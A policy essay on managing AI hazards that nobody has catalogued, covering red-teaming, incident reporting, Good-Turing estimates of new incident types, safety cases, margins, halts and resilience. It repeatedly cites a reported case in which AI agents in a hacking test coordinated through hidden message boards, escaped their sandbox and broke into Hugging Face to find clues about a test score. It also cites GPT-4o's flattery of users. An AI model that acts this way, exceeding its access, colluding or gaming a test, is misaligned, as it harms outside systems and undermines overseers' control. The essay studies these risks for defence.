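Anthropic made no commitments about highly persuasive AI in its March 2025 policy because it thought this ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Meta limited its framework to catastrophes with an identifiable cause that its staff could simulate, to keep the approach practical and based on evidence.

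Both rest on the sensible argument that effort should go where it can achieve something. An engineer can build a filter for questions about nerve agents, but not for questions about a danger nobody has described. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend that Chinese regulators require threshold-based frameworks. The paper compares such measures to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, whereas fire escapes only limit losses. Even *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a sceptical paper by two other MIRI researchers, accepts that test results give policymakers concrete evidence and a shared reference point.

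This is a good reason to put most, but not all, of the effort into named hazards. Some safeguards work even when nobody has described the danger. Better isolation would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face whatever they were trying to do there, and a cautious default classification protects laboratory staff from a virus that nobody has studied. The argument also doesn't justify a company's claim that the dangers it left out are small.

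### Open-ended red-teaming and risk modelling

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding unknown dangers. A developer starts with the dangers in published research and can drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Experts from inside and outside the company then explore the model without a fixed list of categories. If they find something worrying, staff examine it in stages, more thoroughly the more serious it looks. If the danger is new and severe, the developer has to analyse it and revise its risk assessment.

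Their example of a discovery is long context, the ability to take in a very large amount of text at once. Earlier assessments of biological risk assumed that the danger came from what a model had learned in training. But a model with long context can also learn from documents a user supplies, so it might still be dangerous even if its developer removed dangerous biology from the training data.

Risk modelling complements this exploration. Analysts work forwards from an event, such as the theft of a model, to its possible consequences, and backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. Nuclear and aviation engineers do both. Analysts can do most of this work before the final training run, which leaves less to do when a company is impatient to release its model.

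Ziosi and colleagues describe several older techniques for finding hazards. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each feature of a design and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. Here is how planners might have applied this to ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in:

| What the planners might assume | Guide word | What they would ask |
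|---|---|---|
| Agents do not communicate | More | What if they find a way to exchange messages? |
| The sandbox has no internet access | More | What connects it, even indirectly, to the outside? |
| Each task has a solution | Less | What will an agent try if a task is impossible? |
| Staff respond to alerts | No | What happens if nobody stops the test? |

These are simple questions, and answering them would have taken very little effort compared with the damage the attack did. But the right four assumptions are easy to pick in hindsight, whereas a real test has hundreds, and most departures from them are harmless. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that such methods suit fairly simple, predictable systems better than frontier AI, and that long lists of risks can give a misleading impression of completeness.

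Red-teaming is best at finding dangers that an expert can bring out in a few hours or days. It is much less likely to reveal that a chatbot makes people lonelier over a year, or that thousands of copies of a model will cooperate. It also needs scarce specialists with deep access to the model. Outsiders who can see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, but giving them more access makes the model easier to steal or leak.

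The main weakness of red-teaming is that the testers have to think of something the developer didn't. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it depends heavily on skill, often lacks rigour and regularly misses failures before release. Outside testers should help because they have different experience, but in many audits the developer has chosen and paid the assessor and set the scope. Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to suppress outsiders' findings. That promise is useful and easy to make, but it would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the doubts came from OpenAI's own testers.

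### Incident reports that add to the catalogue

Incident reporting lets all developers update their lists of hazards after an accident at one company. That company reports what happened, a regulator or industry body looks for a pattern, and other developers add a test or a safeguard. This can catch problems that are too rare for testers to find or that arise only in real use.

Several governments already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Zhang and colleagues list five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's Code of Practice, 24 hours in California for an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act. These deadlines help officials contain an emergency. Adding a new hazard to the catalogue takes slower work afterwards, and the system for doing that work is weak.

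Ziosi and colleagues report that only a small fraction of AI incidents in existing databases led to any visible response. The databases are hard to combine because they record different details, and there is no agreed definition of an incident. Harm that builds up gradually may never look like an incident. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it collects what journalists find interesting.

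Regulators could fix some of these problems by requiring each report to state what the company has done to limit the damage, and by setting up direct channels for warning other developers. They would also need enough staff to read the reports, since a broad reporting duty could easily produce more than they can handle. But the duty needs to be broader than California's, which mostly brings in reports about hazards already on the list. A catch-all clause covering serious unexpected behaviour would help, as similar clauses do in chemical law.

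Reporting can reveal a hazard only after something has gone wrong. Reporting near misses partly solves this. If OpenAI had reported the message boards in May, other companies could have checked whether their own agents were building them, and METR later found that some were. But a report will come too late if the hazard first appears as a catastrophe.

### Estimating the chance of a new type of incident

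A record of incidents can also give a rough idea of how many surprises remain. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a suitable method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to undiscovered flaws in software. The Good-Turing estimate is:

chance that the next incident is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

Suppose a regulator has sorted 200 incident reports by type, and 12 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next report will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%.

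This works because, if the 200 reports arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last. The last report would be the first of its type only if no other report shared that type, which is true of 12 of the 200. The last report therefore had a 6% chance of being a new type, and the next one should have about the same chance.

Even with a 6% chance per incident, the chance of at least one new type among the next 50 incidents would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. The 6% estimate is imprecise because there are so few reports. A mathematical result cited in *STADS* guarantees only that the typical error is below 1/√200, or about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

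For AI, the estimate is also likely to be too low. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use the method to find gaps in machine-learning data, and assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. AI incidents don't meet that assumption because models keep gaining abilities. A hundred reports about chatbots that could only write text are little help in predicting the hazards of agents that can spend money or run programs. Suppose that 8 of the 12 one-off types appeared among the latest 40 reports, after agents became common. The rate among those 40 would be 8/40, or 20%, more than three times the overall figure. That rate still covers only models already in use, and the next model may have abilities that none of them had.

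Incidents that resemble one another can also lower the estimate. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when successive observations depend strongly on each other, the estimate can stay too low however much data accumulates. In the extreme case where every new kind of attack immediately inspired a copycat, no kind would appear just once, and the formula would give zero.

The estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the reports. Pal and colleagues subdivided wearable-sensor recordings of 14 physical activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. This produced 78 categories and left more of the data in categories with few examples. A regulator who files the Hugging Face break-in under "cyberattack" would record no new type of hazard, but filing it under "cooperation between isolated agents" would add one. A company could therefore lower its estimate by using broad categories.

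The formula also doesn't estimate how severe the next new type will be, but it is still a useful check on overconfidence. A company that thinks its catalogue is nearly complete should be able to show that types seen only once are becoming rare, using categories that outsiders have agreed on.

### Safety cases and dangers their authors have not imagined

A safety case requires the developer to show with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Ziosi and colleagues report that a few developers have written safety cases for particular risks. Some researchers want a broader version, in which the developer argues that the chance of the system causing any catastrophe while in use is below an agreed limit.

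The advantage is that missing evidence counts against the developer. If a company knows nothing about how its agents behave in groups, a reviewer can reject its case without first proving that groups are dangerous. However, writing and checking the case both take a great deal of expert work.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, safety cases for AI often assume that a model can't do harm with an ability it didn't show in tests, and that warning signs will appear before a dangerous ability does. Neither assumption helps with an unlisted hazard, because nobody has tested for the ability or looked for its warning signs.

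A safety case can cover dangers its author has not imagined if something limits the harm regardless of what the model does. Suppose a developer runs a model on a computer with no outside connection, gives it only mathematical problems, and has separate software check each proof before anyone sees it. The developer can argue that the model will cause little harm without listing everything it might try, but the argument depends on the barriers working. OpenAI could have made a similar argument for ExploitGym, and it would have been wrong because it would have overlooked the shared service through which the agents reached the internet. The author still has to imagine how the barriers might fail, but that is much easier than imagining everything a powerful model might do.

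A general-purpose model with millions of users has no such barriers, so its developer has to argue that the remaining dangers are small. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a compelling case that none of the threats it left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues consider persuasion an obvious counterexample, since Anthropic left it out for lack of understanding, not because it had shown the risk to be low. They also note that the policy considered each neglected threat separately, although small risks add up. In another invented example, 30 independent dangers that each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster would together have a 26% chance of causing at least one.

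They want companies to estimate the chance of catastrophe by a route nobody has anticipated, giving a figure such as 5%. They argue that even a rough guess is useful, because a 20% chance calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates therefore often differ by orders of magnitude.

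Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a guess of 0.2% should not be enough to justify a release. But a company that releases a model has already decided that the unforeseen risk is acceptable, and publishing its estimate of that risk would at least let others question it. If a company put the chance of a serious surprise at 1% a year and then had three in two years, people would have reason to distrust its next estimate.

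Ziosi and colleagues are doubtful about safety cases for frontier AI in general. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and such cases are less useful when the risks are numerous and poorly defined. Because a safety case can't rule out unknown risks, a polished one may create a false sense of safety. That is a good reason to treat a safety case as one piece of evidence and to keep other protections even when the case seems convincing.

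### Wider margins, slower releases and halts

A developer that can't describe the remaining danger can still leave more room for error. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in a model, for tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and for users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often don't include such a margin.

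A wide margin on a listed hazard can protect against unlisted ones if dangerous abilities tend to increase together. Collman and colleagues think they do, because frontier models are general reasoners. A model that crosses a threshold in biology may also have other dangerous abilities for which nobody thought to set a threshold. If so, the developer should tighten broad protections, such as monitoring and limits on access, as well as adding a biology filter.

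But margins mainly help when a known hazard turns out to be larger than estimated. Collman and colleagues give the example of old pressure vessels, which engineers built with thick walls because they couldn't calculate the loads precisely. Some still failed through brittle fracture, in which metal cracks suddenly instead of bending. Thicker walls protect well against higher pressure than expected, but much less reliably against a kind of failure the designer never considered.

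Even for a familiar danger, the necessary margin can be far larger than an ordinary one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

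If a developer halts before building a model, it avoids any new danger from that model, including dangers nobody can describe. Campos and colleagues would require a halt whenever a developer can't make its safeguards strong enough to keep risk within a preset limit. One of their example limits is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Collman and colleagues would halt any approach whose total estimated risk, including unforeseen risk, exceeds its expected benefits.

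Deciding when to end such a halt is hard. A company that stops because it lacks a filter can start again once it has built one, but no test can show that no unimagined dangers remain. Meanwhile, people lose whatever good the model would have done. If competitors carry on, the halt may not reduce the overall danger much, which was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause. A long halt over unknown dangers makes sense mostly to people who already think those dangers are very large, as Collman and his co-authors do.

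Releasing a model gradually costs much less. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, which planners use for climate change and disasters. They look for an option that works tolerably well in many different futures, rather than the best option for the most likely one. The method is largely untested for frontier AI, but a gradual release seems to fit it. A company could offer a model to a thousand people, then a hundred thousand, then everyone. It would lose a few weeks of sales if the model was harmless, but fewer people would come to harm before somebody noticed if it wasn't. This would have worked well for a sudden change like GPT-4o's sycophancy, provided that the company looked at more than approval ratings. It would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the main model involved had any customers.

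### Preparing society for the harms that get through

Some hazards will get past all of these measures, so Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of AI policy. A resilient society can absorb a shock, limit the damage and keep its essential functions going. They argue that rules based on advance risk analysis suit AI poorly because the risks are so hard to identify before people use the technology. Making companies pay for harm afterwards works better, but causes can be hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

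Their proposals fall into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- improving technical expertise in government, research on risks and transparency by developers;
- setting up early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and helping defenders to adopt AI;
- encouraging competition, open models and a variety of regulators.

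Many defenses help even when no one knows what the next hazard will be. Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, describes how people dealt with computer worms, once a new and alarming danger, without governments restricting access to the internet. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes.

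The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in the internet's cryptography are a newer example. Cryptographers had already designed the recommended replacement to solve a different problem, attacks by quantum computers.

In the follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is unusual because its risks can emerge without even the developers knowing. Thompson thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would delay other developers' catching up by a few months at most, and that governments would need ever more intrusive controls to keep the restrictions effective. Still, a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix their systems, which was the idea behind Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor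 and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

Most of the expense and work of resilience falls outside AI companies. Schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids would need security testing that many of them can't carry out themselves. Legislators would have to provide money, and many agencies would have to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this, and that the transition to more capable AI will not be smooth by default. A plan that depends on competent government may therefore fail for the same reasons as the laws it is meant to back up.

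The deeper disagreement is about harms that nobody can recover from. Collman and colleagues point out that mass-produced cars were in use for more than fifty years before the three-point seat belt. Many people died, but car crashes could not end civilisation, so there was time to learn. They think there might not be time with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They expect organisations to give an AI system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They also concede that some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

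The Hugging Face break-in gives each side some support. OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had granted them, so it isn't safe to assume that AI systems will gain power only as they earn trust. But Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and defended itself with an open model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. This defence worked partly because the agents were looking for clues about a test score and did limited damage. It would help much less against a system that was trying to stop people from recovering.
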